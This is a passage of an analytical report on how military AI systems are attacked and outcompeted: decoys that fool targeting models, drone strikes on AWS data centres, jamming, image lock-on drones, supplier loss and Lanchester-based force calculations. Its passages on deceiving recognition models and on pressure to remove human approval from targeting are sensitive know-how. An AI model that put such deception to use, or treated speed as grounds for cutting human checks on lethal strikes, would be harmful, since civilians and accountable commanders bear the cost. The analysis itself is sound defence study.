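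Exercises are somewhat better evidence. Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue force used AI-assisted targeting to destroy what looked like the Red force's artillery. Many of the targets were decoys and false signals. By firing at them, Blue revealed its guns, and Red destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. This shows that Chinese units practise deceiving AI-assisted targeting. However, the details come from the winning commander, and it is unclear how far the decoys fooled Blue's AI rather than its sensors or staff. The account mentions no attack on computers, power or data links, so it is little evidence for or against the part of the theory closest to target systems analysis.

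Procurement requests show what a military wants but may not yet have. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, which draws on the PLA's requests to suppliers, points to Chinese interest in decision-support systems and in AI for surveillance at sea and in space. Chinese companies also sell products that fit what the counter-AI articles describe, including inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts and equipment that generates false radar targets. A product catalogue does not show how many military units have such equipment or whether it fools a modern AI model.

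The weapons for attacking fixed sites and networks exist. Wuthnow lists accurate long-range missiles, jammers, anti-satellite weapons and offensive cyber forces, and judges that China is now in a stronger position to carry out system destruction warfare. He expects many of these capabilities to weaken significantly with distance from the Chinese mainland. He also doubts that the PLA's organisation suits a fast, combined attack, because the high command micromanages, units decide by consensus, and officers spend most of their careers in one speciality.

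In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) draw on interviews with military operators from the United States and five Asia-Pacific countries and territories who have dealt with the PLA. They conclude that the PLA could have serious difficulty with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that were not in the plan. They also expect that purges of senior commanders and the division of command between an officer and a political commissar would cause trouble.

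Some American officials are more worried. *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, as saying that China had brought AI into its targeting networks over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". Rounds may have seen classified evidence, but he gave no figures. The two assessments could both be right, since a military can connect its sensors and missiles quickly while its officers remain slow to use them. If so, China is a serious threat to a data centre or power station that it can study for years, and less of one to a computer in a truck that moved last night.

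### When the method fails

Target systems analysis depends on good intelligence. The shared power feed is an excellent target, but only if the enemy knows that both computing sites use it. If the enemy's staff thinks there is an even chance that each site has its own feed, the expected availability after cutting one feed is about 0.40, halfway between zero and 0.804. Cutting the only radio link would still reduce availability to zero, so the link becomes the better choice for an enemy that wants to be sure of stopping the search, even if only briefly.

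The enemy also has to find out whether an attack worked. It might see smoke above a substation without knowing that a generator has taken over. The wars that inspired system destruction are weak evidence that an attacker can gather this kind of intelligence against an equal, because in both wars a far stronger coalition could watch and bomb its opponent for weeks.

The method also assumes the dependencies will stay the same long enough for the enemy to exploit them. If the enemy needs three days to map the headquarters' network and the headquarters moves its computers every two days, the map will always be out of date. Moving often would be especially useful against the PLA if Jones and colleagues are right that it has difficulty with unplanned targets. An analyst studying China faces a similar problem, since the PLA assembles each operational system for a particular conflict and much of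 that system does not exist in peacetime.

An attack on the right target can still fail if the defender restores service quickly. Suppose the enemy can cut the power feed once a day and repairs take eight hours. The headquarters' batteries cover the first half hour, so it loses the search for 7.5 hours, or 31% of the day. A generator that takes over within an hour reduces the loss to at most half an hour, or 2% of the day. The enemy would then have to attack far more often, or find and destroy the generator too.

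CNAS proposes forces that can survive an opening attack and keep fighting. They would have several paths for communications and data, and units could work without contact with higher headquarters. The proposal draws on Mosaic Warfare, a DARPA programme that would build forces from compatible "tiles", such as sensors and weapons, rather than specialised pieces that each fit only one place in a plan. CNAS was writing in 2020 about forces for around 2040, so the proposal is at least as aspirational as the Chinese theory it was meant to counter.

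The headquarters could apply the same idea on a small scale by putting a smaller model on each of ten drones. Suppose this model has a recall of 60% instead of 75%, so the drones find 12 of the 20 launchers rather than 15. If the enemy shoots down three drones, the remaining seven still find about eight launchers. In the original arrangement, cutting the link or the power feed left the headquarters with none. The drones would still have to report what they found, but they can send a position in a short radio burst, which is harder to jam than continuous video.

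Dispersal is less effective when the parts have something in common. If all ten drones navigate by the same satellite signals, jamming those signals could disrupt the whole search. A disguise that fools one copy of the model will probably fool the other nine, and a faulty update could ground every drone at once. A map of the headquarters' equipment would not show these dependencies, but an enemy that traced them might find that one company supplies the software for all ten drones.

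## Attacks on the power, computing, links and suppliers that AI needs

If an enemy jams the radio link in the launcher hunt, the pictures stop within seconds. Losing the company that supplies the model may have little noticeable effect for weeks, because the headquarters' own copy keeps running, though it slowly goes out of date.

### Electricity and cooling

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they need cooling as much as they need power. Suppose the headquarters keeps its computers in a shipping container with 36 kilograms of air inside, and they draw 10 kilowatts. One kilowatt warms a kilogram of air by about one degree Celsius per second, so if the cooling stopped and only the air absorbed the heat, it would warm by 20 degrees in about 72 seconds. The walls and racks also absorb much of the heat, so the rise would probably take several minutes. The computers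 would then slow down to protect themselves, and eventually switch off. If the headquarters' batteries supply the computers but not the cooling, it may not get the half hour of computing it was counting on.

A diesel generator can replace the grid for as long as it has fuel. Running these computers and their cooling would take about 100 litres a day, so the AI-enabled system would depend on fuel deliveries by truck.

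An electromagnetic pulse, such as one from a nuclear weapon, could damage electronics. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes a workshop on how NATO might respond to an AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region. Participants thought that using a nuclear pulse would be highly escalatory and politically unacceptable for NATO. Shielding gives some protection, but it is hard to fit to cheap drones because it adds cost and weight and shortens flight time.

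### Iranian strikes on commercial data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, divides each region into zones so that a fire or power cut in one zone does not stop the others. Its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three zones. AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), from its public status log, records what happened there after the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026.

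On 1 March, objects hit an AWS data centre in one of its UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators. About 17 hours later, a second zone lost power. AWS designs its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and the service worked normally after the first strike. After the second zone lost power, customers had high failure rates when they tried to save or retrieve data. On 2 March, AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. The disrupted services included Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to train and run their own models.

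On 2 March, AWS expected recovery to take at least a day. On 30 April, it expected several months. On 15 September, it announced that it could not restore the data held only in one of the UAE zones.

AWS's Bahrain region fared worse. The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* describes a second disruption there in late March, and Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* covers reports of another strike around 1 April, which Amazon did not immediately confirm. According to a copy of a customer notice in Sentivel's *Increased Connectivity Issues and API Error Rates*, AWS later said that the damage covered several zones and that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the region was effectively offline by September, though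 most customers had restarted in other regions.

Dividing a region into zones works well against accidents. If each of three zones failed independently on one day in 100, two or more would be down together about one day every nine years. But an enemy that can reach one zone can usually reach the next, so the failures are no longer independent. The same applies to neighbouring regions. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reports that the software company tried to move its UAE services to Bahrain and found that critical AWS services were not responding there either. Kong then set up a read-only version, which let customers connect but not change their settings.

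Nobody has publicly shown that these strikes affected military AI. According to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military activity. Fortune also reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Claude for some intelligence functions. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, found no public information that any military used the damaged centres or that the strikes impaired American operations. US rules generally require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases.

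AWS did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the sites had held US government or military work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor quoted in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, thought that the sites might have held contractor data and other non-operational data, but that AWS kept classified and sensitive work in the United States. So the strikes are good evidence that drones can put commercial AI services out of action for months, but not that Iran slowed American targeting.

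Iran evidently sees more targets of this kind. The Intercept (2026) reports that on 11 March Iran's semi-official Tasnim News Agency listed dozens of regional facilities, including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

### Cables, satellites and radio

A customer can move its computing to a distant region only if the links to that region have enough capacity. Gorman warned that few fibre routes and undersea cable landings serve the Middle East, so cutting them could make it hard to move computing elsewhere.

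Satellites are the usual alternative to cables, and Ukraine's forces rely heavily on Starlink, a service of the US company SpaceX. In October 2026, Starlink disruptions were threatening Ukraine's progress in intercepting jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

A backup link usually carries less data, so the AI keeps working but performs worse. Suppose ten of the headquarters' drones normally send continuous video, but the backup can carry only one still picture every two seconds in total, so each drone can send one every 20 seconds. The model recognises launchers in those pictures as well as before, but a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 280 metres between pictures. The headquarters can still find parked launchers but will often lose moving ones.

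Radio links are the easiest to attack near the front because a jammer only has to drown out the operator's signal at the drone. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If the drone is ten kilometres from the operator and one kilometre from an equally powerful jammer, the jamming arrives 100 times stronger than the operator's signal. At 100 metres, it is 10,000 times stronger. The drone therefore tends to lose its link when the pilot needs it most, just before it reaches a defended target.

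Jamming has had a large effect in Ukraine. A pilot steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone into its target by live video. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying these drones were hitting their targets 30% to 50% of the time, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. For new pilots the figure could be as low as 10%. The official named jamming as the main problem. Jamming reportedly brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached their targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025).

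### Positioning signals

Satellite positioning signals, such as GPS, are easy to jam because they are very weak when they reach the ground. Without them, a drone can still photograph a launcher and an AI model can still label it, but headquarters may not know where the launcher is. False signals are worse than missing ones, because the software attaches a precise but wrong position to a correct label and an officer sends the strike there.

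Motion sensors can estimate a drone's position from its last known one, but the errors add up. A drone whose estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown would be off by 200 metres after 20 kilometres. Ukraine's long-range drones correct for this with cameras. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes how a model on board compares roads, rivers and the shape of the ground with satellite pictures that the crew loaded before take-off. This needs no outside signal, but it presumably works less well over water, in fog or snow, or where shelling has changed the landscape since the pictures were taken.

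### How a drone locks onto its target

Image lock-on, or "pixel-lock", lets a drone finish its attack without the radio link. As *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) explains, the pilot flies towards the target and marks it in the video while still outside the jammer's range. The software stores that patch of pixels. When the next frame arrives, a model scores each patch by how likely it is to show the marked object. The software picks a patch based on these scores, steers towards it, and repeats the process with later frames.

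If the chosen patch is 40 pixels right of centre in a picture 640 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, the drone has to turn right by about six degrees. At 25 metres a second, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. A camera taking 30 frames a second takes 600 frames in that time, and the model could lose the target in any of them.

The method dates from the 1970s, when only expensive weapons had it, but cheap chips can now run it. Some newer systems also recognise kinds of object. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters (Pavlov and Hunder, November 2025) that the system was trained to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects. If Mex marked a point some distance from a car, the system would adjust towards the car. Mex said that without this guidance the unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

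Ukraine adopted lock-on slowly at first. According to Breaking Defense (2025), only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones it ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance, which usually controlled just the last 100 to 1,000 metres of flight. Trench Art dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on medium-range drones to 2026. Russia has lock-on too. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with target homing whose developers announced serial production in May 2025.

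### Hit rates with and without lock-on

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the US think tank CSIS, gives the most favourable estimates. It is based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. RBC-Ukraine reports smaller but more direct figures for a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

| Source | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance | Basis |
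|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | 30% to 50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | An official's estimate, and a forecast for AI |
| CSIS | 10% to 20% | 70% to 80% | Interviews |
| RBC-Ukraine, trials | No figure | 10 of 10 | First launches by one unit |
| RBC-Ukraine, combat | No figure | About 10 of 20 | One pilot's account of another unit's first strikes |

The combat result fits poorly with the higher estimates. If the true hit rate were 75%, ten or fewer hits in 20 strikes would happen only about one time in 70. But the unit was new to the module and may have improved. CSIS also counts strikes that land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, a looser standard than hitting a particular part of a tank.

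Even the lower figure would be a big improvement for an inexperienced crew. If one hit is enough to destroy a target, a crew needs almost seven drones per target on average at a hit rate of 15%, but only two at 50%. An experienced crew that already hits half the time might gain nothing. Michael, a National Guard commander quoted by Euromaidan Press, found tests of lock-on "quite inconclusive" and disputed developers' claim that an 80% hit rate beats human operators.

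Lock-on also has a strong competitor in drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's large-scale use of cabled drones had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag or break, but while it holds, the pilot stays in control all the way to the target. Cables are probably the better answer to jamming on short flights, but lock-on has the advantage at distances too great for a cable.

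### The new weakness

Lock-on makes a drone less vulnerable through its radio link but more vulnerable through its camera image. Michael found that the target had to stand out from its background. Another drone operator, Bohdan, called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. A simple tracker can't recognise a tank, so if the tank passes under a tree, the tracker may follow the tree instead. A system that recognises tanks can look for the tank again, but the enemy can use disguises and decoys against it, as against any recognition model. Once the link is gone, the pilot cannot see or correct mistakes.

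An enemy facing these drones therefore needs smoke, netting and dummy vehicles as well as jammers. CSIS reports that AI recognition also detects some camouflage and decoys that fool people, but that the models need continuous updates with battlefield images as enemy deception improves.

### Sensors and skilled staff

When a sensor is lost, the AI immediately stops getting pictures of part of the ground, but the model works as before on pictures from the remaining sensors. Another sensor can fill the gap if a model has been trained on similar pictures. An article in a Modern War Institute collection advises matching training pictures to those in the field in resolution, viewing angle and part of the spectrum. If the headquarters replaces lost daylight cameras with infrared ones on drones, it also needs a model trained on infrared pictures, and it should train that model in advance.

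The loss of skilled people is less visible because the model keeps running after the engineers who maintain it leave or die, but nobody retrains it when the launcher crews change their camouflage. Drone pilots are easier to replace, partly because of AI. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

Kunertova concludes that people are the most vulnerable element of military AI, more so than data, algorithms or computing power, because enemies can deceive them through phishing and because they lose skills as they delegate work to machines. The loss of skills matters most when a unit loses its main AI service and has to work in a reduced way, called a fallback mode. In the launcher hunt, the analyst normally checks the 50 vehicles that the model flagged, which takes 17 minutes at 20 seconds each. Without the model, one analyst would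 need 11 hours to check all 2,000 vehicles. The headquarters would need about 40 trained people to finish in the usual time, and they would be out of practice if the model had been doing the work for a year.

### Losing a supplier without enemy action

In 2026 the US military had to replace an important AI supplier that no enemy had attacked. International Business Times UK's *US Military Used Anthropic AI to Crunch Intel and Pick Targets* explains that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company held to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute led the Trump administration to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

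US agencies ordered to remove Claude had six months to do so, because an immediate shutdown could have disrupted missions under way. Within hours of the order, US Central Command used Claude for planning, targeting support and battlefield simulations in the campaign against Iran, probably through Palantir's platforms, according to The Soufan Center (2026). *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) also cites reports of its use in the attack.

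Replacing a model takes time even when another is available. Staff have to rewrite the standing instructions, reconnect the tools and repeat the tests. The new model may also score the same object differently. If it typically gives launchers 0.55 where the old one gave 0.7, a headquarters that keeps its threshold at 0.6 will miss most of them.

Both sides have a practical argument. A commander who plans around a model needs to know that the supplier will not refuse a lawful task in the middle of a war. But a supplier that accepts every lawful use gives up any say over uses that it considers dangerous. For someone planning a headquarters, the cause of the dispute matters less than the risk that a political decision in Washington will remove a working model from a system in the middle of a campaign.

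In this case the customer's government ended the relationship, but a supplier can also do so. In autumn 2025, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, from its Azure cloud services. Just Security notes that the Israeli military had reportedly used Azure to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI language model, so it stood to lose both the storage and the model.

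Using several suppliers reduces this risk, but only if they are separate. Two language models from different companies could still run in the same cloud. The Pentagon's main cloud contract includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which helps if staff can move a task from one to another. A military can also keep a copy of a model on its own computers, so that the supplier cannot switch it off, although it can stop sending updates. Losing the supply of chips takes longer to have an effect, because export controls that block new chips leave the old ones running.

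### Central and local computing

Many of these losses matter less if the AI runs near the unit that uses it. The headquarters can run it in any of three places, or in more than one.

| | Distant data centre | Computer at the unit | Computer on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The largest models, for many users | A smaller language model and full-size image recognition | A small model for recognition, navigation or lock-on |
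| Exposure | Needs a long link; large, fixed and easy to find | Can move, but enemies may detect its radio and heat | Needs no link to run; enemies can shoot it down or capture it |
| Power | Grid supply and heavy cooling | A generator and regular fuel | The drone's own battery |
| Updating | Engineers change one central copy | Each unit installs the new model | Crews update every drone |

Distance also causes delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip over a 12,000-kilometre cable takes at least 0.12 seconds. An analyst waiting for a summary would not notice, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves more than three metres in that time, enough to miss a truck. Just Security describes this delay as the main obstacle to using AI in very time-sensitive operations, and as the reason militaries move computers closer to the fighting. That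 can also put the computers within range of enemy drones.

A drone's battery limits how much computing it can carry. A drone with a 100 watt-hour battery and motors that use 200 watts can fly for 30 minutes. Adding a 10-watt computer would shorten the flight by less than two minutes, but a 200-watt computer would halve it to 15 minutes, before counting the extra weight. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies therefore train small models on small datasets and run them on cheap chips. This also makes retraining fast.

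Delivering the new version to drones is slower. If a technician needs five minutes per drone, updating 500 drones takes about 42 hours of work. Any drone out of contact keeps the old model. Central updates, including faulty ones, reach everyone at once. Downed drones also leave the enemy with copies of the model. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware in weeks, but Ukrainian developers encrypt the software, which significantly slows the enemy's efforts to build an equivalent system.

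The choice between a central model and small models on the drones depends heavily on how reliable the link is. In the launcher hunt, the central model finds 15 launchers when the link works and none when it doesn't, while the drones' models find 12 either way. The central model finds more on average only if the link works more than 80% of the time. At 70%, it would find an average of 10.5. A headquarters that used the central model when the link worked and the drones' models otherwise would find about 14.

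That result assumes the change between the two goes smoothly. The drones must detect that the link is lost, and the staff must know how to work with brief position reports instead of video. Kunertova recommends that NATO keep secondary systems for passing information and practise using them, rather than make a digital copy of every existing procedure.

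## How an opponent with better AI can defeat a system that works as designed

An opponent with better AI can win by deciding faster, judging better, fielding more machines or adapting sooner. It can do so even if the headquarters has dealt with the other threats, so that its model labels vehicles correctly, the radio link holds and every computer has power.

### Faster decisions

Suppose each side hunts the other's artillery, and a gun stays in place for eight minutes on average after a drone spots it. The simplest model assumes that the gun is equally likely to leave in any minute (about a 12% chance), however long it has been there. Its remaining time then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that it is still there after t minutes is

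P(still there) = e^(−t/8)

| Time from sighting to impact | Guns still there |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 29% |
| 3 minutes | 69% |
| 20 seconds | 96% |

If the headquarters needs ten minutes and the opponent needs three, the opponent hits 2.4 times as many guns from the same number of sightings. Each minute saved is worth more than the one before, so a side that is already fast still has good reason to get faster.

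The opponent can also shorten the time its own guns stay in place. If its AI plans their moves well enough to cut the average stay from eight minutes to four, the headquarters, which takes ten minutes to respond, will find only 8% of the guns still there instead of 29%, even though it works as well as before.

Gun crews follow drills, so their departure times are less random than in the formula. If every gun left exactly eight minutes after the drone spotted it, a strike that arrived after three minutes would catch all of them still in place, while one that arrived after ten would hit nothing. A small difference in speed can matter even more than the table suggests.

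AI shortens only some of the steps. Suppose the headquarters' ten minutes consist of one to send the pictures, four to identify the gun, three to approve the strike and two for the shells to be fired and land. A model that identified guns instantly would cut the total to six minutes, and 47% of the guns would still be there. *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* (Convery, 2024), a reissued 2021 paper from the US research organisation MITRE, cites the US Army's statement that AI and autonomy cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds in its 2020 Project Convergence test. That figure is for one engagement, and a person still approved the target. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a tool meant to speed up the planning that comes before approval.

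As the other steps get shorter, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Convery expects both sides to feel pressure to remove people from parts of the process, because neither commander can slow the fight alone. Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

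Checking targets before firing can prevent many mistaken strikes while losing only a few guns to the delay. Suppose the headquarters gets its response down to three minutes, but only 30 of every 100 vehicles its model flags are guns. Firing at all 100 would hit about 21 guns and send another 70 strikes after ordinary trucks, some of them civilian. If an analyst spent two minutes on each flag and made no mistakes, the headquarters would avoid those 70 strikes and hit about 16 guns, five fewer because of the delay. It would need several analysts working at once to keep up.

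### Better judgements

Speed helps a side little if it looks in the wrong place. Suppose launchers can hide in any of ten valleys, and the headquarters has enough drones to search four a day. If a launcher crew picks a valley at random, the headquarters searches the right one 40% of the time.

The headquarters' assistant sensibly ranks the valleys by how often launchers have used them, but an opponent that uses a model to analyze the drones' flights may be able to predict the ranking. If it predicts three of the four valleys the drones will search, the crew can choose among the other seven, only one of which they will search, and the chance of discovery falls to 14%. The headquarters could restore it to 40% by choosing valleys at random, however good the opponent's model was, but it would then make no use of its own data about good hiding places.

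A better method can improve both judgement and speed. In the Second World War, British controllers used a simple rule called the Tizzy angle to set a fighter's course towards a bomber. Grossman and Goldman write that the rule raised the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude, and that it saved several minutes in setting the course.

Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, expects AI to be most useful in war for "find and fool", because models are very good at finding things in clutter but are also easy to deceive. A January 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, examines the contest between hiding and finding. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of the report's ideas, the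 "fog of war machine", which is software that coordinates decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements so that the other side cannot work out what is real. Its decoys may deceive the headquarters' model, which would be an attack on the AI itself. But it can also move launchers when no satellite is overhead, so that the headquarters' model gets no satellite data on the move.

The RAND team gives two reasons why better AI will not make the battlefield transparent. First, even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. Second, combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means no known method solves every case quickly. The second reason is weaker, because a commander rarely needs the perfect answer to the hardest case, and a quick approximate answer may be enough to aim a weapon.

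### Greater numbers

AI can also let a side put more machines into a fight. If every drone needs its own pilot, 100 pilots can fly 100 drones, but if AI lets one person supervise five, they can fly 500. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much such numbers are worth. In Lanchester's model, each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

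dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

A and B are the numbers of units on each side, and a and b are their effectiveness, measured as the number of enemy units each unit destroys per minute. These equations imply that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger aA² or bB² wins. This result is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength is its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because an extra unit adds firepower and also gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

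Suppose 80 friendly drones meet 100 enemy drones. If all the drones are equally effective, the enemy wins with √(100² − 80²) = 60 left. To match the enemy, each friendly drone has to be (100/80)² ≈ 1.56 times as effective as an enemy drone. If each is twice as effective, the friendly side wins with √(80² − 100²/2) ≈ 37 left.

Good coordination can have the same effect as better drones. If the friendly side fought the enemy's 100 drones 50 at a time, it would win with 37 left, even if all the drones were equally effective. AI that enables a commander to fight a divided enemy helps as much here as doubling the effectiveness of every friendly drone.

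The RAND report applies the law to Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which had roughly nine times the lethality of the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage. In an imagined modern battle, 950 cheap drones therefore defeat 300 autonomous jets that are each nine times as effective as a drone. The law predicts that the drones would lose 646 and have about 304 left. Each jet would therefore destroy a little over two drones on average, not the nine that ScienceBlog describes.

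The report estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If each of the 300 jets cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would together cost about a third less than the jets. Uncrewed aircraft also need no life support or pilot training, and a military can store them for years. However, the drones' owner would have to accept losing two-thirds of them.

A military can buy even more drones for the same money if they are smaller. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that one American Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 first-person-view drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeded, the price of one Javelin would buy 13 successful strikes.

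*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large numbers of cheap drones could help the US military defeat a major power with larger forces. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises a March 2026 article in China's PLA Daily that uses the square law to argue for large drone swarms. The article adds that victory would depend on controlling costs, mass-producing drones and keeping units supplied, and that people would still have to plan and respond to surprises. If both countries follow this advice, neither gains an advantage in numbers unless it can build, deliver and control more drones than the other.

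### What the square law assumes and how well it fits

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) sets out the law's assumptions: the two forces are exposed to each other, every unit can aim at enemy units, nobody receives reinforcements, and each unit's effectiveness stays constant. If the forces instead fire blindly into an area, a smaller or more spread-out force is harder to hit, and the linear law applies. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, without squaring, so the 80 drones would need to be only 1.25 times as effective as the 100 to match them.

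Davis points out that the square law does not fit missiles and attack drones well. It assumes continuous fire, but they arrive in salvos, and the defender can shoot some of them down. The US naval officer Wayne Hughes developed separate equations for this. Suppose ten vehicles each launch six drones at 15 enemy vehicles that have not yet fired. Each enemy vehicle can shoot down two drones, so 30 of the 60 get through. If two hits destroy a vehicle, the smaller force destroys all 15. If both sides launch at the same moment, both lose everything. Hughes's advice was to "Fire effectively first", so speed matters as well as numbers. Dispersal also helps, because vehicles crowded together are easier to find and hit. Davis concludes that forces should stay spread out until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, then gather quickly to take an objective.

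Small differences in quality can also have sudden effects. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one drone swarm attacking another. When the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a critical value, the attacking swarm became as dangerous as one 10 to 100 times larger. The result applies only to that scenario, but it suggests that quality may not reduce to a single number that offsets quantity at a steady rate.

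Lanchester's square law has a poor record in real land battles. J. H. Engel's study of Iwo Jima found a reasonable fit between calculated and actual American casualties, but later studies were less supportive, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018). In the institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), Christopher Lawrence lists nine later tests against land-combat data and says that none established the square law. One of the nine, Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), found that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted.

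Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tried several Lanchester laws on daily records from both battles. The laws fitted about equally badly, and none fitted very well when effectiveness was held constant. That undermines the calculation about the 80 drones, which assumes constant effectiveness. The nine tests are not fully independent, because Lawrence's institute developed the data for all of them, though Lawrence says outside researchers carried out eight of them without the institute's knowledge.

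Kursk and the Ardennes involved infantry, tanks and artillery on difficult ground, and many units were out of contact at any given time. Two groups of similar drones shooting at each other in open sky might fit the law's assumptions better. Until there is good data from such fights, planners can use the law to think about how numbers and quality trade off, but should not use it to predict how many drones will survive.

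### Faster adaptation

A force that is behind in quality or numbers may catch up, but only if it learns faster than its opponent changes. Suppose launcher crews adopt a new disguise every two weeks, and the headquarters needs four weeks to deliver a model that recognises it. The crews introduce disguise A on the first day and switch to B after two weeks. When the model trained on A arrives after four weeks, the crews are switching to C. The model trained on B arrives after six weeks, just as they switch to D, so the headquarters remains two disguises behind.

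Starting a new round of training every week would not solve this. Updates would arrive more often, but each would still contain information that was four weeks old. The headquarters has to shorten the time from the first appearance of a disguise to the delivery of a model that recognises it. If its model finds 75% of launchers in a familiar disguise and 30% in a new one, the results are:

| Time to deliver a new model | Time the model is up to date | Average recall |
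|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | Never | 30% |
| Two weeks | Never | 30% |
| One week | Half | 53% |
| Three days | 79% | 65% |

Cutting the delay from four weeks to two gains nothing, because the model enters service on the day the opponent stops using the disguise it was trained to recognize. A headquarters that judged the effort by its first results might give up just before further cuts in the delay began to help.

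Faster computers may not help much. A four-week update might consist of seven days to notice the disguise, seven to collect and label pictures, one to train the model, seven to test and approve it, and six to install it. Doubling the computing power would save half a day of training. The opponent's crews can change their netting in an afternoon, without having to label pictures.

The opponent has to keep inventing new disguises. If it rotates the same four, and the headquarters keeps the old pictures in its training data, the model will recognise all of them after ten weeks. The crews may also drop a disguise that was working, because they cannot see the headquarters' results. AI could help them by designing new disguises and predicting which will work.

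The war in Ukraine has followed this pattern of move and countermove. Grossman and Goldman write that Ukraine used image lock-on in 2024 to get around Russian jamming, and that Russia regained an advantage in 2025 with drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. They call the pace of AI innovation "analytic tempo". Kasapoğlu, of the Hudson Institute, thinks the war has changed from a contest between drones into a battle fought at machine speed. An article from the Hoover Institution cites Bryan Clark and Greg Little's idea of an "age of adaptability", in which the side that adapts its systems to the battlefield fastest has the advantage. Davis compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

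### The theory of analytic superiority

Grossman and Goldman offer a theory that covers all four of these advantages. They argue that militaries are wrong to race to deploy AI and should aim for "analytic superiority", an advantage in collecting data, building models and putting them into military systems, while preventing the adversary from doing the same. This is broader than peer overmatch because preventing the adversary includes poisoning its data and breaking into its computers.

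In their view, the advantage comes from five things working together. Strategy sets out which problems are worth solving. Data and computing infrastructure make it possible to build models, and operations deliver those models to units that know how to use them. A military can try to do any of these in a new way, or do it better or faster than its opponent.

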